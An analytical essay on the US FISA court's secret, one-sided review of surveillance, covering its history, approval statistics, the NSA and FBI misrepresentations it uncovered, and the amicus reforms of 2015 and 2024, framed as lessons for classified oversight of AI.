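# The FISA Court as a Model and a Warning for Secret Oversight of AI

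## What is the FISA court, and how does it decide in secret?

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, is a US federal court that rules on government requests to conduct surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States. Congress created it in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). The court meets behind closed doors, most of its rulings stay secret, and it usually hears only from the government, in what lawyers call an ex parte proceeding. It has almost fifty years of experience with the problem of how an outsider can check secret work without exposing it, which now also arises in classified oversight of artificial intelligence (AI).

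### Wiretapping before 1978

For decades American presidents approved wiretaps in the name of national security without asking a judge. *Privacy on the Line* (Diffie and Landau, 2007) traces the practice to 1940, when Franklin Roosevelt let the FBI listen in on suspected spies and subversives but told it to keep such taps to a minimum and, as far as possible, to foreigners. According to the book, the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, asked for a renewal in 1946 and left out the limiting sentence. The attorney general added "domestic security" as a ground for tapping, and Harry Truman apparently signed without noticing the change.

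The law restricted police wiretaps first. In 1967 the Supreme Court held that electronic eavesdropping counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. A 1968 statute, usually called Title III, set the rules for criminal cases. To approve a wiretap, a judge must find probable cause (reasonable grounds for belief, well short of proof) that the suspect is committing a listed crime or is about to. An order lasts at most 30 days, the suspect eventually learns of the tap, and the federal courts publish a yearly report covering every order.

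The government could still get around these rules by citing national security. To find the source of a 1969 newspaper story about the secret bombing of Cambodia, the Nixon administration tapped the phones of 17 officials and journalists. It never identified a leaker. The tap on Morton Halperin, a White House aide, ran for 21 months. By the end, Halperin had left the government and was working for a Democratic presidential contender, and the results were going to Nixon's political adviser.

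In 1972 the Supreme Court closed part of the gap by requiring a court order for surveillance of domestic groups, even when national security was at stake. Prosecutors had charged Lawrence Plamondon with bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and the government had recorded his calls without a judge's approval. The dispute became known as the Keith case after the trial judge, Damon Keith, who ordered the government to hand over the recordings. Government lawyers argued that security matters were too subtle for courts to evaluate. The justices answered that if officials could not explain a threat to a judge, one might doubt that they had probable cause. The ruling left open what the Constitution required when the target was a foreign power or its agent, but it suggested that Congress could write looser rules for security cases and send the most sensitive requests to a specially designated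 court.

Congress was slow to act because the Watergate scandal occupied it for the next two years. In 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. The Church Committee examined their activities back to 1936 and found abuses under presidents of both parties, including the wiretapping and bugging of Martin Luther King under Kennedy and Johnson. Agents had opened mail, broken into buildings and collected information on such matters as a senator's wife's interest in peace causes. The committee concluded that the government had often spied on citizens solely for their political beliefs, with no violence or foreign power involved.

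FISA, which drew heavily on the Church Committee's recommendations, was a compromise. The executive gave up its claim to wiretap foreign agents inside the country without a judge's approval. In return, the judge would work in secret and apply a legal test better suited to spying than to crime. Officials had long worried that courts would leak. In 1954, Attorney General Herbert Brownell opposed warrants partly because, he argued, courts could not be trusted to keep wiretap applications secret. The reformers wanted secrecy too, and the Church Committee had proposed exempting foreign-intelligence wiretaps from Title III's disclosure rules. The exemption would cover foreigners generally and Americans involved in hostile intelligence work, except where a defendant needed the material at trial.

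Diffie and Landau regard the result as a retreat from public safeguards, since targets need never be told of a FISA tap and outsiders learn little more than the yearly totals. They are right if FISA is compared with Title III. But national-security taps had never been subject to Title III in practice, and review by any judge was an improvement on what Nixon's aides had been able to do.

### An application, step by step

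The FISA court has eleven judges, up from seven before 2001. The chief justice of the United States alone selects them from among sitting federal district judges, for a single seven-year term. They keep their ordinary caseloads and take turns on duty in Washington. One judge normally decides each request. If the judge refuses, the government can appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review (the Court of Review), whose three judges the chief justice also selects, and then to the Supreme Court.

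Suppose FBI agents suspect an engineer in Ohio of passing secrets to a foreign intelligence service. They write up their evidence and send it through FBI headquarters to the Justice Department, where lawyers who specialize in such cases turn it into an application for a wiretap. An FBI agent swears to the facts. A senior official certifies that the wiretap seeks foreign intelligence and that ordinary methods would not obtain it. The attorney general, or one of a few senior deputies, must approve the application before it goes to the court. The court's own legal staff reads it and often sends back questions, so the government may revise or withdraw a weak request before a judge formally rules on it.

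The judge must find probable cause that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power and uses the phone or account in question. Terrorist groups count as foreign powers. The judge also reviews the "minimization procedures", which limit what the FBI may keep and share about Americans. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government can ask to extend it. In an emergency, the attorney general can start the surveillance before applying, but must apply within seven days under current law.

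Diffie and Landau call this test much less stringent than the one for criminal wiretaps, because the judge need not find that anyone is committing a crime. The difference is as large as they suggest for foreigners, but smaller for Americans. FISA defines an American "agent" largely by knowing involvement in spying, sabotage or terrorism, which usually breaks or may break criminal law. Political speech alone is never enough to make an American an agent.

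The engineer does not know that the application exists, and no lawyer argues against it, although since 2015 the judge has been able to call on a security-cleared outsider, an amicus, in some cases. A judge who approves a criminal wiretap also hears only from the government, but the suspect is notified afterward, and if charges follow, a defense lawyer can challenge the application in open court. The target of a FISA order is notified only if the government decides to use the evidence in a legal proceeding, and most intelligence investigations never lead to one. Even when the target is notified, the trial judge can review the application without showing it to the defense. An error that a defense lawyer would have caught may therefore never be corrected.

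The attorney general reports on FISA surveillance to the intelligence committees of Congress twice a year. When Diffie and Landau wrote, the public received a count of applications and orders. By 1995 the government had made more than 8,000 requests and the court had turned down none. Defenders credited this record to careful preparation of the requests, while critics called the court a rubber stamp. The count alone cannot show who was right. In a note to their conclusion, Diffie and Landau suggest that Congress reconsider the rule that the details of a FISA tap need never become public.

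### The wall between spying and prosecution

Because the FISA test was looser, a prosecutor without enough evidence for a criminal wiretap might be tempted to get a FISA order instead and use what it produced at trial. To prevent this, courts read the 1978 law to mean that foreign intelligence had to be the "primary purpose" of the surveillance. Justice Department procedures from 1995 built on that reading. Intelligence officers who found evidence of a crime were to tell criminal investigators, but the criminal side was not to run the FISA investigation. People called this separation "the wall".

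After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials blamed the wall for keeping investigators apart. Within weeks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which changed FISA to require only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of a tap. In 2002 the attorney general proposed procedures to let prosecutors and intelligence officers work together much more closely.

The FISA court objected in an opinion that it took the unusual step of making public. The opinion described misstatements and omissions in more than 75 applications related to major terrorist attacks. Some applications had wrongly stated that the target was not under criminal investigation. In one case, a single FBI squad had handled both the criminal and intelligence investigations, which were supposed to run separately. The court had already barred one agent from signing affidavits. It now prohibited law enforcement officials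 from directing or controlling FISA surveillance and required a Justice Department office to chaperone meetings between the FBI and prosecutors.

The opinion shows that the judges were willing to confront the FBI, but also how much they depended on it. They learned about the errors from the Justice Department, after the court had relied on the applications.

The government appealed for the first time in the court's history, and the Court of Review met for the first time to hear the case. It ruled for the government in *In re Sealed Case* (2002), holding that the FISA court had misused its power over minimization procedures to keep up a wall that the law did not require. The government no longer had to show that its primary purpose was something other than prosecution. It could not use FISA solely to collect evidence of past crimes, but it could seek evidence for a prosecution if it also had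 a genuine intelligence purpose. The panel was less definite on the Fourth Amendment, saying that FISA's procedures, if they did not meet the standard for a warrant, "certainly come close". Civil-liberties groups had filed written briefs, but the government was the only party, so no opponent could take the ruling to the Supreme Court.

Senators who had voted for the new wording were unhappy with this use of it. Arlen Specter, a Republican, said Congress had meant to make FISA material somewhat easier for law enforcement to obtain, and called it "ridiculous" to conclude that law enforcement could now be the main purpose. Specter and two colleagues reported in 2003 that key FBI agents had little training in FISA and that the bureau kept its own FISA policies secret from staff who needed them. Diffie and Landau infer that the FBI had held investigations back more than the wall had. The evidence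 does not fully separate the two causes, since a rule can also obstruct agents who do not understand it.

They also worried that the change would lead FISA taps to displace criminal ones, and that more surveillance would then escape the notice and public reporting that Title III requires. FISA orders had averaged about 500 a year in the 1990s, and in 2005 the government filed 2,072 applications. This increase alone does not prove that FISA taps were displacing criminal ones, because counterterrorism work of every kind grew after 2001. Diffie and Landau acknowledge that nobody outside the government could find out how often a FISA tap had contributed to a criminal case.

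Their last edition dates from 2007, before Edward Snowden's leaks of 2013 and the reforms of 2015, and long before current AI. It describes a court that, as far as the public knew, ruled on one target at a time.

### Approving rules instead of targets

The Bush administration had already departed from that model after September 2001, when it had the National Security Agency (NSA) intercept calls and messages between the United States and other countries without going to the FISA court. *The New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005. A federal judge in Michigan ruled it illegal the next year, but an appeals court threw the case out in 2007 because the plaintiffs could not show that the NSA had spied on them.

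The administration also had a practical complaint. Much of the world's traffic now crossed American cables or sat on American companies' servers, and intercepting a foreigner's communications there could require an individual court order, even if the same interception overseas would not. In August 2007 Congress passed a temporary fix, the Protect America Act. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected that the court reviewed the government's procedures for targeting people abroad only months after surveillance had begun, could reject them only if they were "clearly erroneous", and never checked whether the agencies followed the rules that protected Americans (CDT, 2007).

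Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, met part of this objection. The court now normally had to approve the rules before collection started and decide whether they satisfied both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. But it still reviewed general rules rather than individual targets. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification that names the kinds of intelligence they want and sets out how analysts will choose targets, what they may keep, and how they may search the results. The targets must be foreigners whom the analysts reasonably believe to be outside the United States.

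If the FBI knew only about the foreign officer and not the engineer in Ohio, an NSA analyst could apply the approved rules and start collecting the officer's messages. No agent would have to swear to facts about the officer, and no judge would look for probable cause. Any messages the engineer sent to the officer would be collected too, and the government could later search for them by the engineer's name, which officials call a US-person query. Justice Department and intelligence officials review the analysts' choices afterward and report violations to the court. The judge depends on the executive branch for nearly everything about how the rules work in practice, whereas in an individual case the judge at least reads the evidence against a named person.

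Section 702 surveillance covers too many people for an eleven-judge court to review an application for each one. According to Michigan Public (2026), a public radio broadcaster, the agencies use Section 702 each year to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners, and the government estimates that the results contribute to over 60% of the president's daily briefing.

A certification can also outlast the law behind it. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal, but the court had approved a certification in March. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) and the Brennan Center for Justice's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* both explain that an active certification keeps the collection lawful until it expires. Both groups want tighter limits on the surveillance, and they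 were responding to supporters of renewal who had warned that it would "go dark" if the law lapsed.

The public learned of that approval from lawmakers and congressional aides because the order was secret. On April 30, Senator Ron Wyden read into the Congressional Record a letter from Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, asking the administration to declassify the order and publish it within 15 days. The order was apparently still unpublished when the Congressional Research Service released *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*.

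## How well has the court checked the agencies that come before it?

The FISA court has hardly checked the agencies if refusals are the only measure. Kadidal, in *NSA Surveillance*, counted five outright rejections among the first 22,987 applications, or about one in 4,600. Judges and critics have argued for years about what such figures mean. Better evidence comes from the few cases in which someone later compared what the government had told the court with what the agencies were doing.

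### Counting refusals

Kadidal's figure covers 1979 to 2006. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a table compiled by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), lists four denials in 2003 and one in 2006, but the 2006 denial was only partial, which leaves four outright rejections. Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, counted eleven denials in 33,900 requests through 2012, an approval rate of 99.97%. The two counts are compatible because the court refused seven more applications, in whole or in part, between 2007 and 2009. EPIC's table therefore has twelve denials, one more than Clarke's count, probably because the two treat partial denials differently.

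In the same table, refusals rise from none in 2014 to 34 in 2016 and 71 in 2017. Much of the increase comes from a change in how refusals are counted. The older figures came from the Justice Department, which counts only final applications. Since 2015 the courts have published their own statistics, which also cover the drafts that the government normally submits at least seven days ahead. If the government drops a draft because a judge signals that it will fail, the courts record a denial, but the case doesn't appear in the Justice Department's count because no final application was filed.

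The Justice Department (2026) reported two sets of figures for 2025. By its own count, the government filed 254 final applications, 250 of them for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified the orders in eight. By the courts' count, the judges received 257 proposed applications, granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The judges therefore changed or refused something in about 3% of the final surveillance applications and 39% of the proposed applications. For the same kinds of request in 2024, figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts put that share at about 26%, with no full denials.

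A modification can be substantial or fairly minor. The judge may rewrite the description of a target, shorten the surveillance, tighten the rules on Americans' information, or require an extra report. But the courts' figures omit some of the court's work, because they don't count cases in which a judge's questions led the government only to add facts to its application.

### The "rubber stamp" dispute

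In *The Secrets of the Secret Court*, Turner accepts that one-sided proceedings usually produce lopsided results, but argues that an approval rate this high should still raise concerns when privacy is at stake. Members of both parties have made similar criticisms. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, said in 2013 that "the government can get virtually anything", and The Record's *Congressional leaders given access to surveillance court in bid for more transparency* reports that House Republicans in particular have called the court a "rubber stamp".

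The judges reply that the count of refusals leaves out weak requests that the government changes or withdraws after hearing from the court's staff. Judge Reggie Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, wrote to Congress that a staff lawyer questions the government about a draft request, writes the judge an analysis of its weaknesses, and then tells the government which way the judge is leaning.

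Walton also reported that from July through September 2013, 24.4% of matters ended with substantive changes to the government's information or to the powers it received, as a result of the court's questions or actions. This figure excluded corrections of typing errors. Walton thought the three months were typical, but warned that deciding whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it could be "a judgment call." The official figures for 2012, which counted only changes to final applications, had shown modifications in about 2% of cases.

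Judge James Boasberg, who sat on the court from 2014 to 2021, made a similar defense at a privacy conference in March 2026. According to MLex (2026), a legal news service, Boasberg said judges required changes to about 20% of applications. They might ask how the FBI knew that the target, not the target's wife, would be using a computer, or whether a suspicious contact could have been innocent.

The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO, a technology magazine, that the data behind Walton's figure were "practically useless" without a better sense of what the judges were objecting to. The same criticism applies to Boasberg's figure. A judge who makes the FBI prove that it has the right computer has protected someone's privacy, but an additional reporting requirement may leave the surveillance much as it was.

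Ordinary courts are no more likely to refuse surveillance requests. Walton pointed out that judges had turned down only five of 13,593 requests for criminal wiretaps between 2008 and 2012. Emptywheel's *Confirmed*, a post on a national security blog, found that in 2016 the FISA court denied eight of 1,485 applications in full, while state and federal courts denied two of 3,170 wiretap requests. The comparison weakens the claim that FISA judges are unusually compliant, but it does not show that either kind of review is thorough. A criminal wiretap is also more likely to be reviewed again at trial.

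Clarke explains why the approval rate cannot show how well the court checks the agencies. Applications take the government time and put its reputation at risk, and it has appeared before this court tens of thousands of times. Its lawyers know what the judges will accept, and in doubtful cases the judges tell them in advance. If one court approved almost anything and another was very strict, the government would send weak requests to the first and only strong ones to the second, and both might approve 99.9% of what they received.

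Judges do not refuse criminal wiretaps more often than FISA applications, even though criminal wiretaps have to meet a higher standard of proof. Clarke uses this comparison to reject another explanation, offered by the former FISA court judge James Carr, that the government wins because FISA's standard is low.

The modification rate is more informative because it reflects at least some work by the court, but it is also ambiguous. The rise between 2024 and 2025 could mean that judges became stricter or that drafting got worse. No such statistic can include errors that nobody at the court noticed.

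### The call records

In April 2013 Judge Roger Vinson of the FISA court issued a secret order requiring the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls, every day for 90 days. The records included phone numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. Newspapers published the order that June after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked it.

The order rested on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand business records and other "tangible things" if there were reasonable grounds to believe them relevant to an authorized investigation. Few of Verizon's customers could have had any connection with terrorism. The government argued that analysts could trace terrorists' unknown contacts only by searching a complete archive, and the court accepted that this made the whole archive relevant. Wyden and fellow senator Mark Udall had warned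 in 2012 that most Americans would be "stunned" by the secret interpretation of Section 215, but secrecy rules prevented them from explaining why.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, the program began after September 11 on the president's authority alone. The court first approved it on May 24, 2006, and many judges renewed it, roughly every 90 days. After the leak, other courts could examine the legal theory and hear arguments from an opposing party. In May 2015, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the program.

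By then the FISA court had discovered a separate problem. In an order of March 2, 2009, Walton acknowledged that nearly all the records concerned people the FBI was not investigating, which would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse the collection. The court had approved it anyway because officials had sworn that it was vital to national security and because strict rules limited how the records could be used. Under those rules, the NSA needed a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that a phone number was linked to a terrorist group before searching the archive for it.

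The NSA had broken this rule from the beginning. It kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and its computers compared the list with the new call records each day. In January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had passed the suspicion test. Yet the NSA had told the court in August 2006 that every foreign number on the list met the standard, and it gave similar descriptions in later reports.

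The judges learned of the error only when the Justice Department reported it in January 2009, more than two and a half years after the first order. The NSA explained that some of its staff had thought the rule covered only "archived" data, an interpretation that Walton said "strains credulity". The agency also blamed a misunderstanding over the draft of its first report. One of its lawyers had asked colleagues to check that everything in the draft was true, and nobody had corrected the description of the list. The NSA said there had been "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

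Walton listed other violations. Thirty-one analysts had searched the records in April 2008 without realizing it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained its staff and changed the software, but two analysts then made unapproved searches with 280 more numbers. In late February 2009, the Justice Department's *Notification of Compliance Incident* (2009) informed the court of another search tool, which had been running automatically since May 2006.

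Walton concluded that the privacy rules had been violated so often that they had "never functioned effectively". He also questioned the program's value. In nearly three years it had produced 275 reports to the FBI, and the government cited three new preliminary investigations. Walton did not find the opening of a preliminary investigation particularly significant.

The court let the program continue, but for about six months it generally required the NSA to get a judge's permission for each number it wanted to search, a much tighter control than before. The NSA also reviewed the whole system and found that the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center had been able to see some of the data in breach of the rules, according to Homan and Kincaid's (2014) case summary for the Clearinghouse. The NSA reported further violations in September 2009, soon after the review.

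Walton's response was far from a rubber stamp. But the court had renewed the program for years based on a false description, and it still depended on the NSA to learn whether the remedies were working.

### Internet messages

In 2011, another large error came to light in the NSA's "upstream" collection, which takes internet traffic directly from the cables and switches that carry it. The agency sometimes could not separate a message to or from a foreign target from other messages bundled with it, so it also collected messages between people inside the United States. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* puts the number of these domestic messages at more than 50,000 a year.

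The government disclosed the problem to the court in the spring of 2011, almost three years after the court first approved collection under Section 702. In October, Judge John Bates ruled that the NSA's rules for upstream collection violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. Bates also complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had revealed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection program. One of the earlier misrepresentations concerned the call records.

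This was a real defeat for the government. In response, the NSA wrote new rules for separating and deleting the messages, which Bates approved in November. But the NSA again failed to comply, and in an opinion published in 2017 the court criticized it for "significant noncompliance" in this kind of collection and an "institutional lack of candor". That year the NSA gave up "abouts" collection, the most troublesome part of the program, which picked up messages that merely mentioned a target's email address or phone number.

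### Carter Page and the 29 other applications

The case of Carter Page suggests that judges can be just as dependent on the agency in traditional applications, even though they read the evidence against a named person. In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to monitor Page, a former aide to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign who had done business in Russia, and it renewed the order three times. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog with access to the FBI's files, identified 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications.

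The FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved CIA contact and had given the agency information about Russian intelligence officers. The applications also relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. When Steele's main source gave FBI agents an account that conflicted with parts of those reports, the FBI left this out of its renewal requests. An FBI lawyer had also altered an email to state that Page was "not a source" for the CIA, and later pleaded guilty to doing so.

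The judges had granted all four requests, and the inspector general's report came more than three years after the first order. Checks before the requests reached the court had also failed. Margulies (2021) emphasizes in *Searching for Accountability Under FISA* that senior Justice Department lawyers had approved the surveillance, and argues that they deferred to the FBI because it had better information. The department later conceded that the last two orders had lacked a sufficient factual basis.

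Page's case was politically unusual, so the inspector general then audited 29 other applications. FBI rules required agents to keep a "Woods file" for each one, with a document supporting every factual statement. The bureau had adopted these rules in 2001, after the court learned of the errors in its terrorism applications. The FBI could not produce the file for four of the 29 applications, and for three of those it did not know whether one had ever existed. The auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all 25 applications they could check.

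Most of these errors were much less serious than those in Page's case. The Justice Department and the FBI eventually told the court that they had found 209 errors in the 29 applications. By their own judgment, four were material, meaning important enough to bear on the judge's decision. The audit shows that inaccurate statements were common and that the court had no regular way of detecting them, but it does not suggest that the court was routinely approving baseless surveillance.

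The court acted quickly once it learned of the errors in FBI applications. Eight days after the inspector general's report, it ordered the government to explain under oath how it would make the applications accurate. In March 2020 it imposed requirements for reporting, training and internal checks, and in April it demanded the names of the 29 targets and an assessment of each error.

The number of proposed applications fell from 1,142 in 2018 to 489 in 2020. Closer scrutiny may have made the FBI more selective. But the decline had already begun, and the pandemic was disrupting investigations, so the court may not deserve all the credit.

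### Depending on one side's facts

In each of these cases the judges learned of the problem from the executive branch, and only after they had approved the surveillance. This is compatible with Walton and Boasberg's accounts of careful review. A good staff lawyer can notice that an application never explains why the FBI thinks a suspect uses a certain computer. But the lawyer cannot tell that an NSA computer is doing something other than what the agency's report describes, or that the FBI has left out a suspect's history with the CIA, because the application may look complete without it.

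Walton wrote in 2009 that the court "must rely heavily on the government" to monitor a program of that size. Margulies calls the problem an impasse, because the court can improve how the FBI and the Justice Department check each other only if both give it accurate information. The law professor Laura Donohue, who has studied the court's declassified rulings, finds that repeated false or incomplete statements have pushed the judges into ongoing supervision of the agencies, a role Congress did not foresee in 1978.

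The court's supervision has had mixed results. In 2018 the court held that the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment, and the Court of Review upheld part of the decision in 2019. Yet an April 2022 opinion described a pattern of "broad, suspicionless queries", including searches for racial justice protesters and political donors. The court could order new rules and more reports, but it was slow to change how thousands of FBI employees searched the data.

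An opposing lawyer would not necessarily have caught every error. A lawyer who saw only the Page applications would have known no more than the judge did. Page could have told the court about his relationship with the CIA, but the FBI could hardly tell a suspected agent that it planned to monitor him. An outsider would have needed access to the NSA's systems, and the skill to understand them, to discover the misuse of the alert list.

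Companies that receive surveillance orders are in a better position to challenge them, because they know about the orders and understand their own technology. In 2022 a service provider challenged a directive to assist with Section 702 surveillance, arguing that the law did not cover the service in question. The FISA court ruled against the government, and the Court of Review affirmed in 2023.

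## Did the 2015 reforms give the court an opposing voice and a public record?

The 2015 reforms gave the court an opposing voice in a few important cases and produced a public record that is late and incomplete. The USA FREEDOM Act, which Congress passed in June 2015 after the Snowden disclosures, set up a panel of outside experts for the FISA court and required the government to review the court's important opinions for release. In September 2026 the government missed the legal deadline for releasing the opinion that all Section 702 surveillance now depends on.

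### What changed in 2015

The Act ended the bulk collection of call records. From late November 2015 the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the court's approval to request those connected with a particular phone number or other identifier. The NSA had to show a reasonable suspicion that the identifier was linked to international terrorism. The company then handed over the numbers that had been in contact with the identifier, and the numbers that had been in contact with those.

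This was a stricter limit than any the court had imposed. In 2009 Walton made the NSA get permission for each search, but the agency still held the whole archive. Under the new system, companies sent the NSA some call records it had no right to hold, so in 2018 it deleted every call record it had received under the Act. It shut the program down the next year.

The Act also dealt with secret law, meaning binding legal interpretations that the public cannot read, such as the reading of Section 215 that had allowed bulk collection. The director of national intelligence, together with the attorney general, now had to review each opinion containing a significant interpretation of law and publish as much of it as practicable, though the Act set no deadline. They could black out secret passages, or publish only a summary if national security required it.

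### How an amicus joins a case

FISA judges could already invite outside arguments before 2015. In *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2021), Chin found only one use of this power before 2013, by the Court of Review in 2002. In the two years after Snowden's leaks, FISA judges accepted seven outside briefs.

Under the Act, the presiding judges of the two courts choose a standing panel of at least five amici with security clearances. If a case involves "a novel or significant interpretation of the law", the judge must appoint an amicus or issue a finding that an appointment is "not appropriate". In any other case the judge may appoint one, for example to explain a technology. The House Judiciary Committee expected the mandatory rule to cover cases that apply settled law to new technology, but not routine applications that depend on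 their facts. Carter Page's case was routine in this sense, so no amicus took part.

The exception soon proved wide. About two weeks after the Act passed, Judge Dennis Saylor had to decide a question about the meaning of the Act itself. Saylor agreed that the question was significant and probably novel, but declined to appoint an amicus because the answer was "obvious". But a judge who has heard only one side is badly placed to know that the other side has no reasonable argument. Saylor added in a footnote that expense or delay might also be grounds for refusing.

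An amicus does not have to oppose the government. The Act's first draft would have created a special advocate with a duty to "vigorously advocate" for privacy, but the final version lets an amicus offer privacy arguments, technical information or anything else relevant. Some of the amici Chin interviewed saw themselves as advocates for civil liberties, while others thought they should give the judge their own opinion, whatever it was.

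The judge also decides which applications, earlier rulings and other documents the amicus may see, and the executive branch can still withhold classified or privileged material. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, a former federal prosecutor, served as amicus in the annual review of Section 702. She argued that the FBI's new privacy rules differed from a 2011 version that the court had approved, but she could not get the 2011 version to compare them. An amicus also needs permission to consult another member of the panel, and the court has refused at least once.

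If the judge rules for the government, the amicus cannot appeal. A draft of the law would have allowed it, but Congress removed that provision. The judge may send a legal question to the Court of Review, but does not have to when the amicus asks. The government can appeal whenever it loses. A mistaken ruling against the government is therefore more likely to reach a higher court than a mistaken ruling in its favor.

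### What the amici reported

Chin approached all seven lawyers who had served on the panel and others whom judges had appointed to single cases. Six current and former amici agreed to talk. Chin also interviewed two former FISA judges and three former senior government lawyers, and read the declassified opinions. The group is small, and most of the amici spoke anonymously, but few other people outside the government have seen the court at work.

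The two courts reported 19 amicus appointments from 2015 to 2020: four in the first year, then one, none, nine, two and three. These covered fewer than 19 cases, because the courts count each person separately when several work on the same case. The FISA court received about 7,300 applications over the same period. Most applications are routine, so the low appointment rate is less troubling than it looks. It is harder to explain why the courts appointed nobody in 2017, the year the FISA court's rebuke of the NSA over upstream collection became public.

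John Cline, the only member of the original panel with much experience defending people in FISA cases, resigned that December without having received a case. He wrote that staying on might create the impression that he was taking part in the courts' work, "when in fact I am not." By 2021, four of the panel's five lawyers were former Justice Department attorneys. One amicus explained that few people outside the government had both the necessary clearances and experience.

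Working conditions for the amici later improved. Jeffress had to read classified files in a Justice Department conference room that was unavailable after 5 p.m. and on weekends. The amici now have their own offices at the courthouse, open at all hours. Several told Chin that the judges, many of whom had disliked the idea at first, had come to value their help. In January 2020 Boasberg appointed the amicus David Kris to help assess the FBI's proposed remedies after the Page affair. But an amicus still has no staff, while the Justice Department has a division of specialists. One amicus said the work would have been better if someone had reviewed it.

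Chin concluded that amici had not substantially delayed intelligence collection but had also done little to change the outcome of cases. The main exception is the 2018 review of Section 702, in which several amici argued that FBI agents should write down why they expected a search for an American to produce foreign intelligence. Boasberg largely agreed and found the FBI's rules unlawful. The FBI later adopted the requirement, and Congress made it law in 2024. Boasberg might have reached the same result without the amici, but they had proposed the remedy.

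### The case for a permanent adversary

Chin thinks small improvements to the panel will not be enough and proposes a permanent special advocate, with an office at the court and a duty to oppose the government. James Robertson, a former FISA judge, gave the basic reason in 2013. He said that judges choose between adversaries, and that what the FISA process does "is not adjudication, it is approval."

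Steven Bradbury, a senior Justice Department lawyer under George W. Bush, told Congress that an advocate would duplicate the work of the court's own staff, who already question the government's arguments. The staff lawyers know the law and the court's past rulings well, but they work for the judges and deal with the same government lawyers every week. One amicus told Chin that the staff's review was a repetitive process "with no fresh eyes".

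Opponents also fear that a permanent advocate would cause delay. The amici's record is some evidence against this, but it is inconclusive because judges appointed them in few cases and could decline to do so when time was short. An advocate who contested every application would slow the court, but one who concentrated on new legal questions and the yearly Section 702 review probably would not. In an emergency, the government can also begin surveillance before it applies to the court.

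The objection about candor is more serious. In a one-sided hearing, government lawyers have a special duty to tell the judge about facts that hurt their case. With an opponent in the room, they might behave more like ordinary litigants and talk less freely to the court's staff. Congress foresaw this in 2015 and specified in the Act that the amicus system does not reduce the government's duties in one-sided proceedings. The misuse of the call records and the errors in the Page applications show that this duty was already an unreliable protection. Still, the court relies on the executive branch to report such problems eventually, so a change that discouraged those reports could leave the court knowing less.

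Chin would also have the advocate audit applications after the court approved them. This part of the proposal best addresses the court's past failures, because an auditor with access to the FBI's files could have found the omissions about Page, as the inspector general did.

Laurence Silberman, one of the judges who decided the 2002 appeal, objected to the whole arrangement. He thought unelected judges should not decide questions that mix law and foreign policy, and he had feared since 1978 that their involvement would let the executive branch avoid responsibility for checking its own investigators. Adding an advocate would not answer this objection and might make the problem worse.

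Congress rejected a special advocate in 2015. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 for a proposal by Mike Lee and Patrick Leahy to give amici a larger role and better access to information, but the bill that contained it never became law.

### The 2024 changes

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The new law required at least one amicus in the court's yearly review of the Section 702 rules. It allowed certain members of Congress and their staff to attend the court's proceedings, and it gave the government 180 days to finish reviewing a significant opinion for release.

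The same law also widened the surveillance by adding international drug trafficking to the permitted subjects and expanding the definition of companies that must help. The expanded definition undid the service provider's 2023 court victory.

The new amicus rule has had some effect. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reports that the court rejected the government's first drug-trafficking certification in February 2025 and approved a new one in April. *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that an amicus warned the court that using Section 702 data to vet foreign travelers could expose the names of Americans. In response, the court limited when the NSA may share those names. The post questions whether the limits go too far, since border officials might have good reason to know that a visitor has ties to an American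 drug smuggler.

Congressional access has been more restricted. The Justice Department sets conditions on attendance, and lawmakers dispute them.

### Fewer searches and better compliance

The best evidence that the 2024 law worked comes from the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a watchdog agency within the executive branch. Its staff found that 98.5% of the FBI's US-person queries between April and November 2024 followed the rules. The figure was 98.66% for the full year to April 2025. The number of queries fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

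An FBI supervisor or lawyer must now approve each of these queries in advance, and an FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer check it afterward. Earlier compliance figures came from samples of field offices, so PCLOB's staff warn against comparing them directly with the new ones. They also could not say how much of the decline was due to the law. The FBI had already made several changes of its own. In 2021, for instance, it stopped including Section 702 data in agents' searches by default.

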